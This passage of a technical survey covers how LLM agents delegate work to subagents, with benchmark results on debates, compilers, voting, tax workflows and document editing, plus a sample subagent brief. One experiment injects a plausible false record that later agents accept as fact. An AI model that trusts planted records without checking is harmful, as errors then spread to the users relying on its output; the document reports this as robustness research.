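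Some errors were about as common in successful debates as in failed ones. Faulty reasoning appeared in 35% of each, and misuse of tools or evidence in 39% of the successes and 38% of the failures. Someone who read only the failures might have concluded that faulty reasoning caused a third of them. Other errors were much more common in the failures. Agents stuck to a wrong reading of the question in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes, and agreed too early in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes.

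These differences still don't establish causes. If a debate ends with the wrong answer, nobody corrected the mistake, so a label such as "failed recovery" nearly restates the result. The researchers had to change the setup to find a cause. When they let agents look up documents for questions that require linking several facts, the failure rate fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

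No such comparison exists for delegation. The 17% share for repeated steps in the transcripts of Cemri and colleagues might mean that repetition ruins runs, or that agents repeat themselves constantly and usually succeed anyway. Until somebody labels successful delegated runs in the same way, the shares are useful mainly as a list of things to look for.

### Anthropic's research system

Builders can change a system and see whether it improves, which a reader of transcripts can't do. Their accounts need some caution because most come from companies that sell the systems they describe. These companies choose which projects to write about, rarely publish their tests, and often change several things at once.

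Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes briefs in the most detail. The system answers research questions by searching the web and a user's documents. A lead agent plans the work and starts subagents, which search in parallel and report back. Another agent adds the citations.

At first, the lead agent wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others looked into supply chains in 2025. Each interpretation was reasonable because the instruction didn't specify a period. The two subagents also duplicated work because neither had been told about the other. A subagent can't avoid repeating another's work unless its brief defines the limits of its task, which is why Anthropic's list of what a brief needs includes clear boundaries.

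Anthropic dealt with the excessive number of subagents separately, by giving the lead agent rules of thumb:

- A simple factual question needs one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls.
- A direct comparison needs two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each.
- Complex research may need more than ten subagents with clearly divided responsibilities.

These rules concern how much to delegate. Even an orchestrator that writes excellent briefs could start 50 subagents for a question that one search would answer.

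On Anthropic's internal test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. Anthropic gives the example of a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched for them one after another and failed, while the team divided up the companies. WebSwarm and the other systems in Song and colleagues' experiment did best on this kind of wide, divisible search.

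The figure is weak evidence about the briefs, because the team also used far more computation. Anthropic estimates that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the team probably used nearly four times as many as the single agent. Anthropic also found that token count alone explained 80% of the differences in performance on BrowseComp. A single agent with as many tokens might have closed much of the gap, though it might also have run out of context. The benefit can also be small with a stronger model. Claude Opus 4.6 gained only about three points from delegation on BrowseComp.

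Anthropic warned in 2025 that the design is a poor fit for tasks in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other. It also said that most programming has fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does.

### Cognition's argument for a single writer

In the same week, Walden Yan of Cognition, the company that sells the programming agent Devin, published an essay titled *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Yan imagines an orchestrator that has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The orchestrator assigns the background and pipes to one subagent and the bird to another. The first builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that doesn't look like it belongs in a game and doesn't move like the one in Flappy Bird. A final agent then has to combine the two.

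Giving both subagents the original request, as the template in *AOrchestra* does, would let them know which game to copy. Yan argues that this isn't enough, because the bird and the background could still come out in different visual styles. Neither subagent can see what the other is drawing, and the request doesn't specify a style. Every action involves small unstated decisions, and two agents acting at the same time will make some of them differently.

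Yan concludes from this that agents should share their full histories, not just messages, and that a system should avoid having agents make decisions that can conflict. The simplest design that satisfies both conditions is one agent doing everything in sequence. When the history becomes too long, another model can compress it into the main events and decisions, though Yan admits that this is hard to do well.

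Flappy Bird is an invented example, and the problem is not always as hard as it suggests. An orchestrator could choose a style, a screen size and the strength of gravity before writing either brief, just as the online shop's orchestrator could have settled how the stock function reports a shortage. Yan is right that an orchestrator will not think of everything, but how much damage the choices it misses do depends on the work. Clashing drawing styles ruin a game's appearance, while subagents that look up facts about different companies make few choices that could conflict.

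The essay also gives a real example of one model misreading another. In 2024, large models were bad at producing code edits in the exact format that programs required. Many products, including Devin, therefore had a large model describe the change in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often made the wrong edit because the description was slightly ambiguous. By 2025, according to Yan, a single model more often both decided on the edit and made it. The hand-off caused errors even though the task was narrow, a single edit to a single file, but the small model's weakness may have contributed as much as the wording.

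Cognition softened this position in a 2026 follow-up. It now supports having several agents work on a task as long as only one makes changes and the others review or advise. Reviewers can disagree without breaking anything, because the agent making the changes decides whose advice to follow. When Lyu and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol choose how to divide the work, it mostly chose a similar arrangement.

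### A compiler by sixteen agents

A project at Anthropic seems to contradict Cognition's argument, because 16 agents changed the same program at the same time. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini describes how agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. After nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

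The project had no orchestrator to write briefs. Every agent ran in a loop with the same general instructions, started each session with a fresh context, and chose its own next job. An agent claimed a job by saving a small text file, named after the job, in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same job, the version control software accepted the first file and the second agent had to choose another job. Agents starting new sessions learned what had already happened from notes and progress files.

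This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, since each agent could take a different one. Once most of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program. Progress stopped when they reached Linux. Compiling Linux is one enormous job, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes, which made running 16 agents no more useful than running one.

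Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. For each attempt, a program compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the result worked, the new compiler had handled its share correctly, and if not, the fault lay in that share and the program could narrow it down further. Each agent now had different files, so the agents found different bugs and could work in parallel again.

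This worked because a finished compiler could stand in for the missing parts, which made the job divisible. Better instructions, or more information about what the others were doing, would not have done that. A team building something new has no finished version to use in this way. The method also missed some pairs of files that worked separately but failed together, and finding them took another technique. The online shop, whose two halves passed their own tests, had the same kind of fault.

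The compiler was also unfinished. It relied on GCC for one early stage of booting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it produced ran more slowly than code GCC produced with all optimisation turned off. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke features that already worked. The project shows that 16 agents can build a compiler this way, but Carlini did not run a single agent for comparison, so it does not show that 16 are better than one.

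### Planners and workers at Cursor

Cursor's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) describes an attempt to coordinate many more agents, also without a leader at first. The agents were equals and used a shared file to see what the others were doing, claim a task and update its status. A lock prevented two agents from claiming the same task, but some agents held it for too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents slowed down to the output of two or three. Cursor replaced the locks with a scheme in which an agent could read the file freely, but its change failed if the file had been altered since the agent read it.

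That removed the queue, but with nobody in charge, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for the whole program, and the work went on for a long time without progress. Similarly, several models in Anthropic's groups that built a text game avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files.

Separating two roles made the division work. Planners continually explore the code, create tasks, and can start further planners for particular areas. Workers each take one task, finish it, and submit the result, without coordinating with other workers or considering the overall project. After each cycle, another agent judges whether to continue, and the next cycle begins with fresh contexts.

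Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts between the workers' changes, but dropped it because it held up the work more than it helped. The workers could resolve the conflicts themselves. Cursor writes that the prompts influenced the system's behaviour more than the choice of model or the surrounding software did. That supports the view that instructions matter, but it refers mainly to prompts that Cursor's staff wrote and revised over many runs, rather than to the tasks the planners wrote, which nobody tested before use.

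In its best-known test, the system worked on a web browser for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Programmers who tried the published code soon afterwards reported that it did not compile, so the line count is poor evidence that the parts written by different agents fitted together. It is still evidence that hundreds of agents can keep working without blocking each other, which the earlier versions could not do.

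### Folding subagents back into one agent

Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 22, 2026) advises business customers to use fewer subagents. Many of these customers had built systems that classified the user's intent, sent the request through a fixed series of steps, and then passed it to one of several specialists under an orchestrator. According to Anthropic, a single agent with skills frequently gave better results than such a system or one huge prompt, often faster and at lower cost. Skills can give one agent a specialist's knowledge without a hand-off.

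One customer had about a dozen specialist subagents behind a single public assistant. Users noticed the delays, and the company struggled to keep the assistant's tone consistent. Anthropic blames such designs partly on the way large companies work. Each team builds an agent for its own product, then somebody connects the agents into a system that mirrors the organisation chart. If a shopper wants to return one item and exchange another, one agent has to hand the request to another only because separate departments handle returns and exchanges.

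Anthropic doesn't publish the figures behind this advice and uses vague words like "frequently", so readers can't tell how often the single agent did worse. The advice also promotes skills, Anthropic's own format. But Anthropic charges by the token, so it has little to gain from telling customers to use fewer tokens, and the advice agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that one agent usually matched a team at equal cost.

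Builders who do not sell agents have come to similar views. *Building an internal agent* describes an agent for a company's own staff. The developer often thought it needed subagents "and then always found an alternative that felt more natural". The developer eventually added them, partly out of interest in the problem, and later found a use for them in workflows that ordinary code controls. Willison warns against dividing work among dozens of specialist agents, because a coding agent can debug or review its own work if it has enough tokens left.

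Anthropic still recommends subagents in three situations. The first is when a single agent's performance measurably declines because its context has become too full. For that case, an earlier Anthropic guide recommends giving a subagent the jobs that produce more than 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task, and for which the orchestrator can state exactly what information it needs back. Looking up a customer's order history meets these conditions, but diagnosing the customer's problem does not, because nobody knows in advance which details will matter.

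Subagents are also suitable when several tasks can run in parallel and the system can discard each context afterwards, as in the research system. Finally, they can help when a single agent has trouble choosing among its tools or has contradictory instructions. For example, it is easier to run a sales agent told to recommend upgrades and a separate support agent told never to sell anything than to run one agent with both rules. But sometimes the contradiction is an oversight, and deleting one rule is simpler than adding a second agent.

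## Does a narrower task help?

The usual advice for delegation is to give each subagent a small task with precise limits. "Small" can mean that the task has few steps, leaves few decisions open, or involves few files and tools, and a task can be small in one of these ways but not in others. Renaming a function throughout a large program takes hundreds of edits across many files but hardly any decisions. Choosing how an online shop will store prices may take a single edit, but the rest of the program depends on the choice. Willison's subagent could read the whole project, but it had only one question to answer and could not change anything.

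Each kind of narrowing deals with a different problem. Fewer steps give random mistakes less chance to accumulate, fewer open decisions leave the subagent less to guess, and fewer files and tools leave less to distract it.

### Mistakes over many steps

Suppose a model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the job. The chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps it is about 0.004%.

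Splitting the job does not change this by itself. A hundred subagents that each take one step, with the same 99% success rate, also finish the job 37% of the time. But splitting makes it cheap to repeat a step and compare the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, propose repeating each step until one answer has k more votes than any other. If a single attempt is right with probability p, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the right answer wins with probability

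1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a million steps. A job of 1,000 steps then succeeds about 99.9% of the time and takes roughly three attempts per step. A job of a million steps would succeed only 36% of the time, but requiring a lead of four votes would raise that to 99%.

Voting works badly on long pieces of work because two attempts at a long piece rarely match exactly. In Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost of a job is proportional to 1/p^(m−1), where m is the number of steps in each piece. With p = 0.99, pieces of ten steps cost about 9% more than single steps, pieces of 100 steps cost 2.7 times as much, and pieces of 1,000 steps cost about 23,000 times as much. The pieces therefore have to be fairly short, but making them as short as possible saves little. Ten-step pieces might be cheaper than single steps in practice, because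 the formula leaves out the saving from sending the instructions once instead of ten times.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Errors are independent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) calls this assumption fragile, and the package names that all of Churilov's models invented show why.
- Only one wrong answer competes with the right one. This is a cautious assumption, since the right answer wins more easily if the wrong ones are scattered.
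- Somebody knows the steps in advance, and a program can tell whether two answers are the same.
- The right answer comes up more than half the time. If it comes up only 40% of the time, voting with k = 3 lowers its chance of winning to 23%.

The last condition fails when a brief omits a fact and the most common guess is wrong. If a project writes dates in an unusual format and the brief doesn't mention this, most subagents will use the usual format. Voting corrects random errors, but here it will select the wrong format because most subagents lack the same information and make the same mistake.

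### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks requires 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests by other researchers, strong models working alone usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but almost never with more.

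An ordinary program ran the experiment. For each move, it gave a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position. Once a reply had a lead of three votes, the program passed that move and position to the next copy. The program discarded any reply longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such replies often came from a model that had become confused. About one in ten replies over roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter replies.

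The system made every move correctly. Most moves needed only three votes, but one needed 18. On that move, some replies read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. These replies chose the same illegal move but wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so the program counted them as two separate answers. Had they matched, the wrong answer would have had more votes. The errors were not independent, even though the task was very uniform.

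The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise every other turn, and on the turns in between to make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk, so the model has no open decisions to make. It needs only the current position and the previous move, and a program can check whether two answers are identical. People wrote the prompt, with blanks for the program to fill in, so no model had to write instructions for another.

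Meyerson and colleagues chose these conditions to test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can devise one. The result is good evidence that short steps and voting can remove random errors from a very long job, but it doesn't show that an orchestrator could find such steps in an ordinary job.

In a smaller experiment, the models themselves chose how to split the multiplication of two large numbers, then voted on the splits and the answers. With enough votes, this system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But multiplication also divides cleanly into parts that each have one right answer.

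### The same work for one worker or five

Most comparisons of narrow and broad tasks also change the tools, the instructions or the amount of computation. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) tried to change only how much each worker had to do. The job was to work out the value-added tax on an invented sale, often between two countries. It had five parts: classify the goods, decide which country's rules apply, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the seller or the customer must pay the tax to the state.

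All the workers used the same inexpensive model, and an ordinary program passed results between them. Santos ran 40 cases five times in each arrangement, so each row covers 200 runs. The last two columns count runs by which part went wrong first.

| Arrangement | Correct | Tokens per case | Wrong country | Wrong final decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent, no orchestrating program | 75.5% | 11,899 | 30 | 19 |
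| One worker | 72.0% | 11,317 | 23 | 33 |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 14,590 | 0 | 19 |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 13,591 | 7 | 17 |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 15,845 | 6 | 39 |

Two or three workers did best, but 40 cases are too few to be sure. None of the planned comparisons remained statistically significant after Santos corrected for multiple testing.

A worker that handled the whole case often chose the wrong country, and dividing the work nearly eliminated this mistake. With five workers, however, the last one had to combine four records the others had written, and it made errors about twice as often as the last worker did in arrangements with two or three. Dividing the job further had mostly moved the errors to the step of combining the records.

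Santos also replaced one record in each case with a false one that was plausible and correctly formatted. Accuracy fell by about 32 points with one worker and by 46 to 49 points with several. A format check could not detect the false record, and later workers treated it as fact. An assumption injected into a brief could spread the same way.

In another test, Santos forced a worker to time out and start again. The single worker then got 88.0% right, the best result in the study, but used almost three times as many tokens as usual. Santos suggests that the restart led to extra complete attempts, which had to pass the program's consistency checks. The finding was unplanned and needs repeating, but it raises the possibility that retrying the whole job with checks would help at least as much as dividing it.

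### Twenty edits to one document

Files are harder to keep intact than a list of disks. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models edit the same documents repeatedly. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounts, recipes, subtitles and sheet music. Every edit comes with its reverse. For instance, a model might split a ledger into one file per expense category, then merge the files in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so a program can measure the damage by comparing the two versions.

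The main experiment ran ten such pairs, or 20 edits, each in a fresh session. The model received a document of 3,000 to 5,000 tokens, along with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it didn't need. At the end, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 80.9% of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%. These three, the frontier models of early 2026, had corrupted about 25% of the content on average. The average across all 19 models tested was 50%.

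Laban and colleagues then varied the conditions. These are the shares of content that GPT-5.4 preserved:

| Condition | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main experiment | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Without the irrelevant files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| Documents of 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Documents of 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |
| With tools for files and code | 89.2% | 68.3% |

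Smaller documents and fewer irrelevant files both helped, and the benefit grew with the number of edits. After two edits, removing the irrelevant files made almost no difference, so a short trial would have missed most of the effect. Damage continued in longer runs, and after 100 edits GPT-5.4 had preserved less than 60%.

This is good evidence for giving a subagent less material, but it is also evidence against relying on short tasks alone. Every edit was already a separate task with a fresh context and a clear instruction, yet the damage stayed in the document and carried over to the next session, as in Cuadron and Gupta's chains of programming requests.

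The damage was also uneven. More than 80% of it came from pairs of edits in which the document lost at least ten points, while many other pairs left it almost intact. Checking the document after each edit could therefore prevent most of the loss, if the check caught the right kind of error. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a program can detect by counting the entries in a ledger. The frontier models mostly altered content without deleting it, so the program would also have to compare the amounts.

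Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and says that current products can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools. This is plausible, but the note includes no measurements of such products. It also points out that Python code lost less than 1% on average. The results are probably out of date for the best models, since OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4 in 16 months.

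### More pieces, more interfaces

Dividing a job also creates parts that have to fit together. If n agents write parts that all depend on each other, n(n − 1)/2 pairs have to fit, which is 3 pairs for three agents, 10 for five and 45 for ten. Suppose the orchestrator settles the shared choices in advance, so that any two parts fit with probability 0.94, as in the earlier calculation with six choices. If mismatches are independent, everything fits 83% of the time with three agents, 54% with five and 6% with ten.

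Few jobs have that many dependencies between their parts. If ten parts form a chain, each depending only on the one before, there are nine boundaries, and all the parts fit together 57% of the time. Ten separate web searches have boundaries only with the orchestrator, not with each other. Where an orchestrator divides the work therefore matters more than how many pieces it makes.

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) turn this into a rule in *When to Use Subagents*. They represent a job as a network that links each step to every earlier step it depends on. A link is a bridge if removing it would split the network in two. A bridge is a good place for a hand-off, because only one earlier result has to be passed on. The full network exists only once the job is finished, so their system, SAIGE, has to predict the bridges as it works. When it doesn't find one, the same agent continues.

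They compared SAIGE with a single agent and with three general methods for dividing work, using at most four agents. These are the scores with GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Task | One agent | Three general methods | SAIGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command-line jobs | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 |
| Writing a Python library | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Research reports | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday tasks | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 |

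The results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro are similar. On command-line and programming tasks, SAIGE mainly avoids the losses of the other methods and doesn't reliably beat a single agent. On everyday tasks it does much better than a single agent while using about the same number of tokens, so extra computation can't explain the gain. Lyu and colleagues saw a small gain from subagents on the same library-writing benchmark, but they used a stronger model that chose how to divide the work.

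In some systems, subagents start subagents of their own. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates from 1,012 transcripts that about one brief in sixteen leads to work that misses its target. At that rate, ten briefs would all be on target only 53% of the time. The estimate is rough because it depends largely on one system and on Cemri and colleagues' broad category of coordination failures.

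He also estimates that only 57% of findings survive each summary. That figure is less convincing because it measures how often an agent mentioned the result of a search that had returned only one, and an agent may be right to ignore a useless result. He's argument for layers is stronger. A mistake in a subagent's context disappears when the subagent finishes, unless it gets into the report, while a mistake in the orchestrator's context stays there for the rest of the job.

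Very small tasks also take time to describe. *APWA* (2026) notes that an ordinary program can define thousands of subtasks almost instantly, while a model may need seconds to write each brief. It therefore has a model write one template for many subtasks. Meyerson and colleagues likewise used one template for more than a million moves, but this works only if the tasks differ in only a few details.

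### Purpose and judgement

A brief can also be too narrow in the decisions it allows. The essay *prompt engineering is dead*, from exe.dev, which makes the coding agent Shelley, argues that models have become both more obedient and better at judging what a situation requires. It describes goals as "durable" and orders as "brittle", because nobody can write rules in advance for every situation a subagent will meet. If an orchestrator passes on orders without their purpose, the subagent will follow an order that no longer makes sense, even though it could have made a good decision itself.

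The essay contains no measurements, but other evidence supports parts of its argument. In Xu and Wu's experiment, agents mostly obeyed a guidance file that contradicted the existing code. The essay's advice to delete most skills goes too far, since curated skills raised pass rates considerably in *SkillsBench*, where shorter guides also helped more than the longest ones. The essay's author still uses rules too. One of the three lines in the author's file of standing instructions forbids agents to push code to a shared repository under any circumstances. A strict ban on an action that is hard to undo can still leave agents free in everything else.

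Shelley deals with the loss of purpose by giving every subagent access to a database of all the conversations, where it can look up what the user wrote. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement, in which each subagent has its own limited objective and the system keeps the user's original request as the overall goal.

Passing on everything is also risky because some of it may be out of date. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) gave subagents old notes and enough current evidence to solve the task. The old notes hurt models of middling ability most. Stronger models usually detected conflicts between old and newer notes, but all models did worse when they had nothing to compare an outdated note with. Selecting what to pass on was the most reliable remedy. An orchestrator can do that and still quote the user's request, which is usually short.

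### Training models to delegate

Most remedies so far are instructions that people write for the orchestrator. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that such instructions would become unnecessary. Users used to improve a model's answers by adding "let's think step by step", but developers then trained models to reason without the prompt. Epoch AI expected the same to happen to rules such as Anthropic's on how many subagents to start. With enough practice, a model could choose the number after seeing each task instead of following one rule for all of them.

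Epoch AI also named two limits: the cost of running many agents and the need for tasks that divide into parts with little shared context. It believed most economically valuable tasks can be divided this way, but acknowledged that the share is unknown.

A commercial example, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, followed within months. Moonshot trained the model's orchestrator by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The result is an agent swarm, which *SwarmBench* (2026) defines as a system whose orchestrator creates subagents during the work, chooses their roles and tools, and runs them in parallel. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Kimi's swarm can have up to 100 subagents and take 1,500 coordinated steps. Training penalises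 the orchestrator for starting subagents without making real progress in parallel. Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to repeat the training.

Newer work trains models to delegate at lower cost as well as to get good results. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains only the orchestrator and leaves the subagents unchanged. It rewards good results, low cost and plans that are complete enough to carry out. *EdgeWise* (2026) trains a small Qwen3.5 model to hand some of its work to the much stronger GPT-5.5. On a set of command-line jobs, the small model alone solved 29.1% within three attempts, and GPT-5.5 alone solved 82.0%. The trained pair also solved 82.0%, at 35% lower cost than GPT-5.5 alone. In two agent programs not used in training, the pair cost about a quarter less than GPT-5.5 and solved about three percentage points fewer jobs. These comparisons count the small model as free, so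 the real savings are somewhat smaller.

Higher scores after training don't prove that a model has learned to write better briefs. Xu and colleagues' small model gained about as much from training without subagents as with them, and Lan and colleagues' model also improved with delegation switched off.

Agents in current use also don't seem to delegate for the reason developers usually give. He examined 743,819 tool calls and found that agents mostly started subagents near the beginning of a session and were, if anything, slightly less likely to start them as their context filled up. An orchestrator that plans ahead might reasonably do this, but it would have to foresee which parts of the job will need a separate context.

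### One brief, rewritten

In a made-up example, a small company asks an agent to correct the currency on its invoices. The orchestrator has already looked at the code, and it writes this brief:

> Fix the currency handling in the invoice code. Be thorough and make sure nothing breaks.

The subagent would have to guess which currency is wrong, which invoices to change and what counts as broken. A better brief might read:

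```text
User's request: "Invoices to Swiss customers show euros. They should
show francs. Leave the ones we've already sent alone."

Your part: make invoices/render.py show the total of each unsent
invoice in the customer's currency.

The code should use this function, copied from billing/money.py:

    def convert(amount: Decimal, to: str) -> Decimal
    # raises RateMissing if there is no exchange rate

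The caller should let that error through rather than fall back to euros.

Unconfirmed: customer.currency seems to hold the currency code.
Check this before you rely on it.

Limits: edit only invoices/render.py and tests/test_render.py.
The design is up to you.

The check needs two new tests, one with a Swiss customer and one with a sent invoice. Both should appear in the output of `pytest -v tests/test_render.py`.

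Report: the files you changed, the test output, and anything you
could not open or check. If convert is missing or works differently,
stop and describe what you found. Don't write a replacement.
```

This brief limits the files and settles the decisions that affect other code, but it doesn't limit the number of steps. Nobody has tested this exact combination of lines, and some have stronger evidence than others.

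The quotation at the top lets a subagent compare its part with the user's words and notice if the brief is about the wrong thing. The subagent also learns why sent invoices matter. In the searches that Stojanovska and colleagues studied, the subagent had no way to notice when GPT-5 turned a novel into a song.

The next line names the exact file and the invoices to change. It is probably the best-supported line in the brief, because agents in Ji and colleagues' maintenance tasks rarely guessed the target correctly when it was described vaguely.

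The orchestrator copies the function from the source file because a name written from memory may be plausible but wrong, and a subagent may accept it. The models that Dasu and colleagues tested usually accepted invented npm packages. The copied lines also show what happens when there is no exchange rate. The briefs for the stock database and checkout lacked this kind of detail.

Marking the guess about customer.currency as unconfirmed gives the subagent a reason to check it. The sessions in *SkillsBench* that received the guess about millimetres as fact never questioned it. No experiment has compared marked guesses with unmarked ones, so the benefit of marking them is an inference.

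The subagent may edit at most two files because larger documents and irrelevant files made results worse in DELEGATE-52. It may read other files, since it has to look elsewhere to check the currency field. It is free to choose the design because of the essay's argument about judgement, and because curated guides made results worse on 13 tasks in *SkillsBench*.

The check requires both new tests by name because a command can appear to succeed without testing anything, as the outdated command sometimes did in Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment. The test with a sent invoice covers the case a quick trial would miss, as the shop's test did by ordering more mugs than were in stock.

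The last lines include a request to report failures as well as results, and they give the subagent an alternative to inventing a function. Such requests had mixed success in the search experiments, so the software that runs the subagent should also attach its own record of failed commands.
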